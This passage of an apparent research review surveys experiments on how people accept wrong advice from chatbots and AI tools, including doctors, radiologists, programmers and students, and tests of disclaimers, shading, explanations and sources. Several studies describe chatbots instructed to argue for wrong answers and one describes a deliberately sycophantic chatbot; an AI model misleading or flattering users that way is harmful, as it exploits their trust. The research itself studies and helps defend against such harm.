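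Almost all of that difference comes from people who started out right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their estimated chance of accepting the adviser's wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who started out wrong, the chance of accepting a correction fell only from 83% to 77%. Someone who is confident because she understands the physics of a helium balloon can test the adviser's argument against what she knows, while someone equally confident in a mistake has no sound reasons to defend it with.

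In the early trials of the third experiment without feedback, hints persuaded students slightly more often when the hints were wrong (32%) than when they were right (25%), so knowledge alone presumably didn't protect the students. In conversations, the rate was 81% when the adviser was right and 48% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion exposes the weaknesses of a false position. In a few conversations, the model abandoned its wrong answer. Without those conversations, the overall advantage of right answers is slightly smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = .053), though the link with confidence remains.

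Confidence is still an unreliable defence against wrong advice. Students gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of these confident answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, where the study detected no advantage for right answers.

In the third experiment, students without feedback rejected about half of the early wrong answers that contradicted their own but, oddly, trusted the same adviser no less on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The always-wrong adviser had also agreed with them on the two other early questions, which probably made them trust it more.

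### Mistake or deception?

At the end of the first two experiments, students rated from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had been wrong and how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. They also rated two possible explanations for any wrong advice: that the adviser had made errors, and that somebody had instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
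|---|---|---|---|
| How often it was wrong, with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong, without feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Would follow its advice, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Would follow its advice, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| It made errors, with feedback | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| It had instructions to mislead, with feedback | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

Students without feedback had some idea that the worse advisers had made more mistakes, but they couldn't tell an adviser that was always wrong from one that was wrong half the time. What they noticed didn't affect how often they followed an adviser's final answer. Students with feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as unreliable (2.5 out of 7), but 61% still accepted its next answer. They may have been so unsure of that question that even a poor adviser seemed better than their own guess.

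Students found both explanations for the errors about equally likely (last two rows of the table). In fact, the model was following instructions. Students had some reason to suspect this, because the consent form said that the study involved deception and the model's answers to all four questions were wrong. Someone guessing on four questions with two options each has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all wrong. But these questions were designed to be tricky, and an honest adviser with the usual misconceptions might well have missed all four.

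The two explanations call for different responses. If a chatbot makes mistakes in physics, people can stop asking it about physics and still use it to plan a holiday. If it has instructions to mislead them, its good answers may only be there to win their trust. The students couldn't directly tell which explanation was true, since a mistake and a deliberate lie can read exactly the same.

Results were inconsistent when students got no feedback. In the second experiment, students thought the always-wrong adviser was less likely to have made errors than the one that was wrong half the time (4.1 versus 4.9), and saw no difference in deceptiveness. In the third, students without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as more deceptive than the always-right one. Hints had no such effect, so something in the conversation raised their suspicion.

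### The same record from a chatbot and a person

Of the experiments covered here, only the fourth by Jones and colleagues gave a chatbot and human advisers matching track records. It compared GPT-5 with other participants rather than experts. Each adviser had been right in either two or all four of the earlier conversations, and everyone being advised got feedback.

| Adviser | First conversation | Fifth, after a perfect record | Fifth, after being right half the time |
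|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 50% | 51% | 45% |

All these figures combine right and wrong answers, and they cover only people who disagreed with the adviser. The record made a 35-point difference for GPT-5 and a 6-point difference for the humans. Each group had 53 to 77 people, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 18 points, and a modest effect is possible. The difference was still significantly larger for GPT-5 (p = .002).

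The perfect record also made GPT-5's errors more dangerous. About half of its final answers were wrong, but people rejected only 10% of all its final answers. Even if every rejected answer was wrong, people still adopted about four in five of its wrong answers.

Whether GPT-5 gained trust from its perfect record depends on which first conversations the fifth is compared with. Jones and colleagues had planned to use everyone's first conversation, and found no reliable increase. But GPT-5 was mostly right in those first conversations, which made it more persuasive from the start. The 74% in the table comes only from the group where GPT-5 was equally likely to be assigned a right or wrong answer. The rise from 74% to 90% is barely statistically significant (p = .041), and because they chose this comparison after seeing the data, it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

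They offer two explanations for why a good record helped the human advisers so little. First, people may expect a machine to be consistent, so its past answers seem a better guide to its next one. Second, the humans argued badly even when they were right. One defended a true claim by saying that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, and someone who reads that may think the adviser was just lucky.

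The exit survey fits both explanations. People noticed how often each kind of adviser had been wrong, but they rated only GPT-5 as more reliable when its record was good (5.4 out of 7, against 4.3 when it was mixed). The human advisers' records were also partly artificial, because the researchers had decided which answers the advisers would defend. A doctor who had been right four times would have relied on her own knowledge and could explain her answers, so her record might matter as much as GPT-5's did, or more.

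### Abandoning an algorithm that errs

These results seem to conflict with the 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people are less likely to choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when the alternative is a less accurate human. In their experiments, people made forecasts such as how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or to a human's, either their own or another participant's.

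The results on advisers' track records partly resolve this conflict. GPT-5's persuasiveness fell far more than the human advisers' when half the answers in the record were wrong instead of none. That fits the claim that people punish errors by algorithms more harshly than errors by humans. But GPT-5 was more persuasive to begin with, so after two errors in four answers it was still at least as persuasive as the human advisers.

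The remaining difference may come from the decision people faced. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose one forecaster for a whole series of forecasts, and a small loss of trust can reverse such a choice. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people decided about one answer at a time, so they could distrust the adviser in general and still find its latest argument convincing. The statistical model gave no arguments, which made it more like the one-line hints. People who knew that the hints had always been wrong followed the next wrong one only 6% of the time.

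An error also meant something different in each study. Forecasts of student performance are nearly always off by some amount, whether a person or a model makes them, so people who dropped the model for its errors usually ended up with a worse forecaster. But it is sensible to stop relying on a chatbot that has been wrong on all four questions, each with a definite right answer. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people judged a good adviser too harshly, whereas the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues mainly show people relying too much on a bad one.

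### Programmers and invented column names

In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) tested both problems in one experiment, using advice from a real AI tool. They wanted to know whether AI literacy, an understanding of what AI can and can't do, helps people handle bad advice. Peer reviewers assessed the study plan, published as *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, before the researchers collected any data.

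The plan was for people with programming skills to solve three short Python tasks. For each one, they would write their own code, see code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and revise their answer. They would then learn how well their own code and Copilot's had performed on hidden tests. Copilot's advice would be good on the first and third tasks, but half of the participants would get bad advice on the second. In the plan's example of bad advice, the task is to remove incomplete rows from a table. Copilot has no access to the data file, so it fills in likely column names, and its code refers to made-up columns called "Location", "Industry" and "Sector".

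Leffrang and colleagues predicted that AI-literate people would take less of the bad advice and then relatively more of the good advice on the next task, because they would understand that Copilot had merely lacked information. Only the first prediction seems to have come true. The researchers report that AI-literate people took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". These people were somewhat better at telling bad advice from good, but they were also more reluctant to take advice in general, so they missed some useful help.

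*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that in a sample of 542 programmers, bad advice reduced advice-taking by 5.6% on the task itself and by 9.4% on the next task, when the advice was good again. These figures are second-hand and need checking against the full results. If they are right, people reacted more strongly after feedback had exposed the error than when they were looking at the faulty code, and the later reaction was misdirected because the advice was good by then.

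More people may have corrected the errors than the small drop on the bad task suggests. The plan measures the weight of advice by how much people changed their code relative to how much it first differed from Copilot's. Someone who copied Copilot's code but deleted the three invented column names would count as having taken most of the advice, despite catching the error.

The study can't show how many people noticed the error, because the researchers planned to exclude anyone who couldn't say afterwards on which task Copilot had done worst. They also measured AI literacy rather than teaching it to a random half of the participants, so people with higher AI literacy may differ in other ways, although the plan adjusts for programming skill and attitudes to AI. The study also had no human adviser. A colleague who had never seen the data file might have invented column names too, and the study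 can't show whether the programmers would have forgiven a colleague more easily than Copilot.

According to OwnYourAI, more literate programmers were more likely to trace the error to missing information, saying things like "I think the AI didn't know the variable names". Less literate ones tended to blame the AI's general ability. The students who talked to GPT-4.5 faced a similar problem, because its errors came from instructions they couldn't see rather than from a lack of ability. The programmers had an advantage because they could look at the data file and work out what information Copilot lacked.

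### Errors that outlast the adviser

People may keep making an adviser's mistakes after the advice stops. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* with a made-up diagnostic AI that put the label "positive" or "negative" above pictures of supposed tissue samples. The AI was not a chatbot and gave no reasons for its labels.

Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and participants judged whether a patient had an invented disease by deciding which colour was more common. In the first experiment, 169 psychology students were split into two groups, and only one group saw the AI's labels. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, all of which had the same 40/60 mix of colours. The rule was simple enough that students working alone got only about 7% of these ten wrong, but those who saw the AI's labels got about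 22% wrong.

In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online classified samples either with an AI's labels for the first 60 samples or alone throughout. While the labels were available, the AI group misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for the group working alone. After the labels were removed, the AI group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the other group. The AI group was also more likely to extend the AI's error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer.

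In this experiment, 58% of the people who worked with the AI said afterwards that they had detected errors in its advice. The other 42% reported no errors, although they had seen ten wrong labels that contradicted a simple rule. The question may have prompted some people to say yes, and it didn't cover when they noticed the errors or how many they saw.

In the third experiment, 197 people did half of the task with the AI and half without it, in either order. On-screen messages made it clear when the AI was off. People who began with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples with its help and 33% after it was gone, a drop small enough to be due to chance. About 81% of all participants said they had detected mistakes.

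People who first learned to do the task alone were no harder to mislead, although Vicente and Matute had hoped they would be. They got 7% of the critical samples wrong on their own, but 37% once the AI began labelling the samples. Many went along with labels that broke a rule they had already shown they could apply.

People may have kept making the errors because they learned a new rule from the AI, for example that a sample with slightly more light cells counts as positive. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people who had stopped looking closely needed time to get back into the task. That would fit the partial recovery in the second experiment, but it doesn't easily explain why people classified evenly mixed samples in the direction of the AI's error. A human supervisor who mislabelled the same samples might have passed on the error just as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

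## Does professional knowledge protect against wrong advice?

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about the questions they were answering. Most experiments on professionals come from medicine, where doctors and nurses can check advice against years of training. In these studies, people with more training or experience generally coped better with wrong advice than their juniors, but it still misled many of the experts.

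### Doctors with a flawed ChatGPT

The most direct test with a chatbot is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). In 75 minutes, 44 doctors diagnosed six patients from written descriptions. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting ChatGPT's advice was optional, and both groups could also use conventional references. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the advice, and describes the planted errors as clinically significant.

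Three doctors scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' top-choice diagnoses were 90.5% accurate with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

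These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors in three of them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, top-choice accuracy on the flawed cases was about 62%, a fall of 29 points. If the errors also had no effect on doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, accuracy on those cases was only about 50% among doctors who did. Both figures are rough, but they better reflect the danger of a single wrong recommendation than the 14-point gap does.

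Some of that fall may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from flawed advice, because the comparison group had good advice from ChatGPT. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis alone but caught it with good advice adds to the fall even if the flawed advice didn't mislead her. A group with no advice would have separated the two effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that included such a group. The trial's 50 doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, which suggests that good advice adds little. But those were different doctors with different cases, so the result may not apply in Pakistan.

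Every participant in the trial had AI training, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show that such training doesn't work, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of this. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. Among the programmers in the previous section, those with higher AI literacy did take less bad advice. The trial also didn't have students or laypeople diagnose the same cases, so it shows that medical knowledge isn't enough to catch every error, but not how much that knowledge helps.

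### Experience and wrong mammogram ratings

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much knowledge protects against wrong advice by comparing 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Sánchez thinks their study gives the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the source seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, which didn't exist. Unlike a chatbot, the supposed AI only offered a rating, and the radiologists couldn't question it.

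| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists outscored the least experienced by 26 points when the suggestion was wrong, but by less than 3 points when it was right. Observing them with a reliable system would therefore have shown almost no benefit from experience.

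Inexperienced radiologists adopted at most 80% of the wrong suggestions, and very experienced ones at most 55%. These are upper limits because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and choose a different wrong rating, and the table doesn't separate those cases. If every wrong rating matched the suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists followed right and wrong suggestions equally often, so their discrimination (d′) was zero, while d′ for the very experienced was about 0.8. If some wrong ratings were the radiologists' own, d′ was higher for both groups.

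There are good reasons not to expect falls this large in a hospital. Sánchez notes that the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answer. The study was also small, with 27 radiologists, or an average of nine per level of experience. But the AI's ten correct suggestions at the start may have raised trust, much as a perfect record did for GPT-5 in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. A good clinical system would build up a much longer record, which could raise trust further.

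The pattern is similar in X-ray interpretation, but the losses are smaller. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measures how participants' answers changed after they saw an AI's verdict and a heatmap. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points among all participants and by 13.0 among students. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by twice as much, 9.6 points, among students.

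The losses may have been smaller than in the mammogram study because participants had already committed to an answer when they saw the AI's. But the two studies used different images, readers and scales, so this is only a guess.

### Wound images and 223 professionals

A larger study, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), tested 223 doctors and nurses on photographs of wounds. They had to decide whether a wound showed maceration, which is swelling and softening of tissue that has been wet for too long. Participants first judged images alone, then each made six decisions with recommendations from an image classifier. Like the mammogram suggestions, these recommendations didn't come from a chatbot.

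Kücking and colleagues report an odds ratio of 10 for the effect of the recommendations. They say this made people "ten times more likely" to decide correctly after a right recommendation, but that confuses odds with probability. If people were right 50% of the time after a wrong recommendation, an odds ratio of 10 would put them at about 91% after a right one, which is a large effect but less than twice the accuracy.

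Adding the AI made no clear difference to overall accuracy compared with the first phase, when people worked alone. Right recommendations raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, say that wrong recommendations made people significantly less accurate than they had been alone. The comparison with unaided accuracy makes the study more informative than the mammogram figures, which only compare right advice with wrong advice. However, if the wrong recommendations were the classifier's natural mistakes, they may have been on harder images, which would explain some of the lost accuracy.

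Better decisions were associated with doing well in the first phase (odds ratio 2.44), longer work experience (1.89) and a relevant qualification (1.40). If these effects multiply, as this kind of model normally assumes, someone with all three advantages would have about 6.5 times the odds of a better decision as someone with none. That is less than the factor of 10 for getting a right recommendation instead of a wrong one, so by these estimates the best-prepared professional with a wrong recommendation would do worse than the least prepared one with a right recommendation.

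But the odds ratios combine accuracy on right and wrong advice. An experienced nurse may have done better because she caught the AI's errors, or because she was better at judging wounds with or without help. To show that knowledge protects against wrong advice, a study would have to find that it makes more difference when the advice is wrong than when it is right, as the mammogram study did.

### An answer of one's own

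Most obviously, knowledge lets an expert work out the answer without the adviser. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) showed 481 healthcare professionals 30 wound images with no AI advice. Those with a relevant qualification, such as dermatologists and certified wound nurses, got 85.0% right, compared with 73.2% for the others. The images were meant to be clear, since six wound experts had agreed on every one.

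More years of work did not predict accuracy once the researchers adjusted for qualifications and other factors. In the later study, where people had AI advice, those with more experience tended to make better decisions. Perhaps people learn more from experience about judging advice than about judging wounds, which would fit the mammogram results. The contrast could also come from differences between the two samples or in how the researchers measured experience.

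An expert who has her own answer still has to judge whether it is more likely to be right than the AI's. The image classifier got 90% of the same 30 images right. Suppose a qualified nurse who is right 85% of the time uses it, and her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. They will disagree on 22% of the images, and the classifier will be right in about 61% of those disagreements. If an unqualified colleague who is right 73.2% of the time uses it instead, the classifier will be right in 77% of their disagreements. If the nurse knows nothing else about an image, her best policy is to defer to the classifier whenever they disagree, and she will then adopt all of its errors.

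This result weakens the hope that experts will catch the mistakes of an AI that performs better than they do. To do better than she would by always accepting the AI's answer, an expert must be able to tell which of her own answers, or which of the AI's, are reliable.

Experts also sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% working alone and 39% with the AI. The AI's error in these cases was a missing warning, which is harder to question than a wrong diagnosis because there is no claim to examine. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

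Experts may get worse at making judgements on their own if they stop practising doing so. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of those done without it. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or a seasonal effect could explain the drop.

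### Confidence in that answer

Knowledge might also protect people by making them confident enough to reject bad advice. This works only if their confidence matches their accuracy, which it did to some extent among the 481 wound-image participants. People with high confidence in their ability to spot maceration got 84.2% right, compared with 75.4% for those with low confidence. The link remained after the researchers accounted for qualifications. But people rated their ability in general, not their certainty about each image, so the ratings don't show whether they could recognize which images they had misjudged.

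In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were confident and right resisted the chatbot better. None of the medical studies here shows whether this also explains why experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better. Digital Health Insights reports that in dermatology, trained clinicians were much harder to persuade than laypeople when a language model's explanations conflicted with their own judgment.

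That resistance is a problem when the clinician is wrong. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but doctors who could consult it scored only 76%. Doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers didn't test this, and poor prompting could also explain the gap. If doctors did dismiss correct suggestions, making doctors more confident would prevent some overreliance but increase underreliance.

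Low trust in AI doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge either. Among the 223 doctors and nurses, trust in AI had no significant effect on how accurate their decisions were.

### Cheaper checking

Experts may not know an answer in advance, but they can often check it faster than laypeople can. Sánchez hypothesizes that the effort needed to check an answer explains why AI has helped clinicians find growths and cancers more than it has helped with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can look at a spot that a program marks on an image, but checking a chatbot's proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis.

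*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study from ordinary practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Clinicians can check that diagnosis against the heart tracing, and they apparently didn't accept the error in the other three quarters. Liu, Han and colleagues cite an earlier review as showing that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify.

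The results with mammograms and wound photographs are harder to reconcile with this hypothesis. Participants had everything they needed to check the advice, and many still made mistakes. An image makes advice easy to check only for someone who can read it well, so the better results of the very experienced radiologists fit the hypothesis. But even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

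The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could look things up. The trial can't show whether those who missed the errors had checked and found nothing wrong or hadn't checked at all. The remedy depends on which happened, since more time would help only the doctors who ran out of it, and more medical knowledge would do little for those who never checked. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would make checking easier for some doctors chosen at random, for example by giving half of them a link to the relevant guideline, and would compare specialists with juniors.

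### Would they have followed a colleague?

The trial in Pakistan, the mammogram experiment, the study of 223 professionals, the X-ray feedback study and the eye-tracking study have no group that received wrong advice from a human. They therefore can't show that doctors or nurses defer to a machine more than to a colleague. A junior radiologist may be at least as likely to accept a wrong rating from the head of department as from a machine.

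*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* makes a good case for including physicians who are not experts in the task. Doctors often get second opinions from colleagues, and judging someone else's suggestion is a different task from making a diagnosis from scratch.

In Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, radiologists accepted fewer of the wrong diagnoses than less specialised doctors did, but it made no significant difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Sánchez takes this as a sign that overreliance reflects how clinicians handle advice under uncertainty, whatever its source. That interpretation fits short written diagnoses, but it may not apply to a chatbot that can counter a doctor's objections.

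### Outside medicine

There is little evidence from other professions. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, warns that psychologists may accept wrong recommendations from AI, but the main experimental evidence he cites comes from doctors. Research within healthcare also has gaps. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a scan.

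The closest case outside medicine is the study of programmers who received code with invented column names. Everyone in that study could program, so it can't show how much the skill protected them. Programmers can also run code and see it fail within seconds, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, and a psychologist may never find out.

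## Do explanations, sources and warnings help people reject wrong advice?

Professionals often accepted wrong advice even when they had everything they needed to check it. Chatbot designers have tried to make errors easier to catch with features such as warnings, shading on doubtful words, explanations and links to sources.

To be useful, an explanation, source or warning has to help people tell right advice from wrong, because making them warier of all advice can also lead them to reject correct advice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong.

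Only two of the experiments below, both on moral advice, included a human adviser. The others can't show whether explanations, sources and warnings would work as well against a human expert's errors.

### A disclaimer, shaded words and a missing answer

Bo and colleagues tested three changes to GPT-4o's advice on their law school admission questions and jars of beans. About 100 people saw each version, and about 100 more saw the advice unchanged. For one group, the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A second group saw red or pink shading on the words GPT-4o had generated with the least confidence. For a third group, the advice gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the recommendation themselves.

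The table gives the results for the law questions. It counts only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Shaded words | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

All three changes made people adopt wrong answers less often, by 12 to 19 points. People also followed less of the right advice when it had shaded words or no stated answer, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04).

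That result is surprisingly good, because the disclaimer appeared under every piece of advice, right or wrong, and so could help only by getting people to check. Checking takes time, but people spent little longer on advice with the disclaimer than on unchanged advice. Bo and colleagues also tested this ratio 12 times, once for each change on the law questions and three times for each on the jars, using different definitions of reliance. One p-value of .04 among 12 tests is weak evidence, and the disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio on the jars.

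Leaving out the answer on the jar task made people use less advice, both helpful and unhelpful, and hardly changed how well they told helpful advice from unhelpful advice. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People had to finish a calculation to see the recommended number, and Bo and colleagues suggest that many thought it wasn't worth the effort.

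### Later tests of warnings

On the law questions in Bo and colleagues' study, people who saw the disclaimer adopted fewer wrong answers, although they did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate. If anything, these results suggest that warnings change behaviour more readily than awareness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites the study as the most direct evidence for the opposite conclusion.

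The review's description fits a later experiment better. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear. Others also read about the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced their belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends. Since the chatbot sided with everyone, the experiment can't show whether a warning would help people tell good advice from bad.

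Some people even find a disclaimer reassuring. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), one participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it said. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For information about AI, the average rating was 3.11 among people who saw a disclaimer at the top of the page and 3.12 among people who saw none. The researchers take this as a sign that people ignore familiar banners, but the rating may not measure influence at all, because the second group had no disclaimer to be influenced by.

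The wording of a disclaimer may matter. People surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked general statements such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred specific instructions such as "double-check for accuracy", which is the kind Bo and colleagues used. The survey measured which wording people like, but not whether they check. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day, and their participants saw it only four times.

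### Marking the doubtful words

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. An interface can shade the words to which the model gave a low probability, but these aren't necessarily the words most likely to be wrong. For example, a model may give "large" a low probability because "big" would fit equally well, and then give the name of the wrong drug a probability close to 100%.

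Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared this kind of shading with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer and with a diagram that gave a score for each step of the reasoning. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. A control group saw the same answers with no sign of uncertainty.

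People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than the control group did, but none of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the extra agreement was probably split about equally between right and wrong answers. By contrast, Bo and colleagues found that shading made people follow advice less. Shading did not clearly help people tell right advice from wrong in either experiment. People may sometimes assume that unshaded words are safe to trust.

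People who saw the diagram did fewer internet searches and opened fewer links, so a display meant to encourage caution partly replaced independent checking.

Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when those answers included "I'm not sure, but..." The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

### Why explanations support wrong answers too

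Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT and think aloud. Each person answered three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. Participants said that explanations and sources affected how much they relied on ChatGPT, and they became suspicious when it contradicted itself.

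Participants then answered the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

To test explanations and sources, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a prepared reply from "Theta", an invented AI system. Theta was right four times and wrong four times. Some of its replies were a single sentence, and others added an explanation, three links to sources or both. People saw the reply together with the question, so the share who agreed with Theta includes people who would have chosen the same answer without it.

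| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People given only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so each addition should be judged by how it changed the rates of agreement. Averaged over replies with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 9 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 7. It made people more willing to follow Theta but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

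This is because ChatGPT, which wrote the explanations, produced a fluent paragraph whether the researchers asked it why the right answer was correct or why the wrong answer was. Readers who know the subject can check the details, but others can judge little except how convincing the paragraph sounds. Such an explanation is an argument for the answer and doesn't necessarily show how the model reached it, though many of the people who thought aloud believed that it did.

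Explanations may help more when a model writes them for its own answers. Students in Zhang's study were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong when the advice came with a written justification.

### Arguments for and against

If an argument for a wrong answer can make it more convincing, an argument against it might help people reject it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged whether eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1 were correct, four of which were, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

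Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes out before answering), and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
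|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both arguments. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace helped people accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments helped them accept somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

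Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, and all the differences in the last column are smaller than that. Two-sided arguments are still worth testing in a bigger study, especially where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Links that most people don't open

Sources did the most to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8, averaged over replies with and without explanations. That fall is much smaller than the 22-point fall that payment with feedback produced on Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

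The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one still adopted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who opened none. Without sources, the rate was 81%. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

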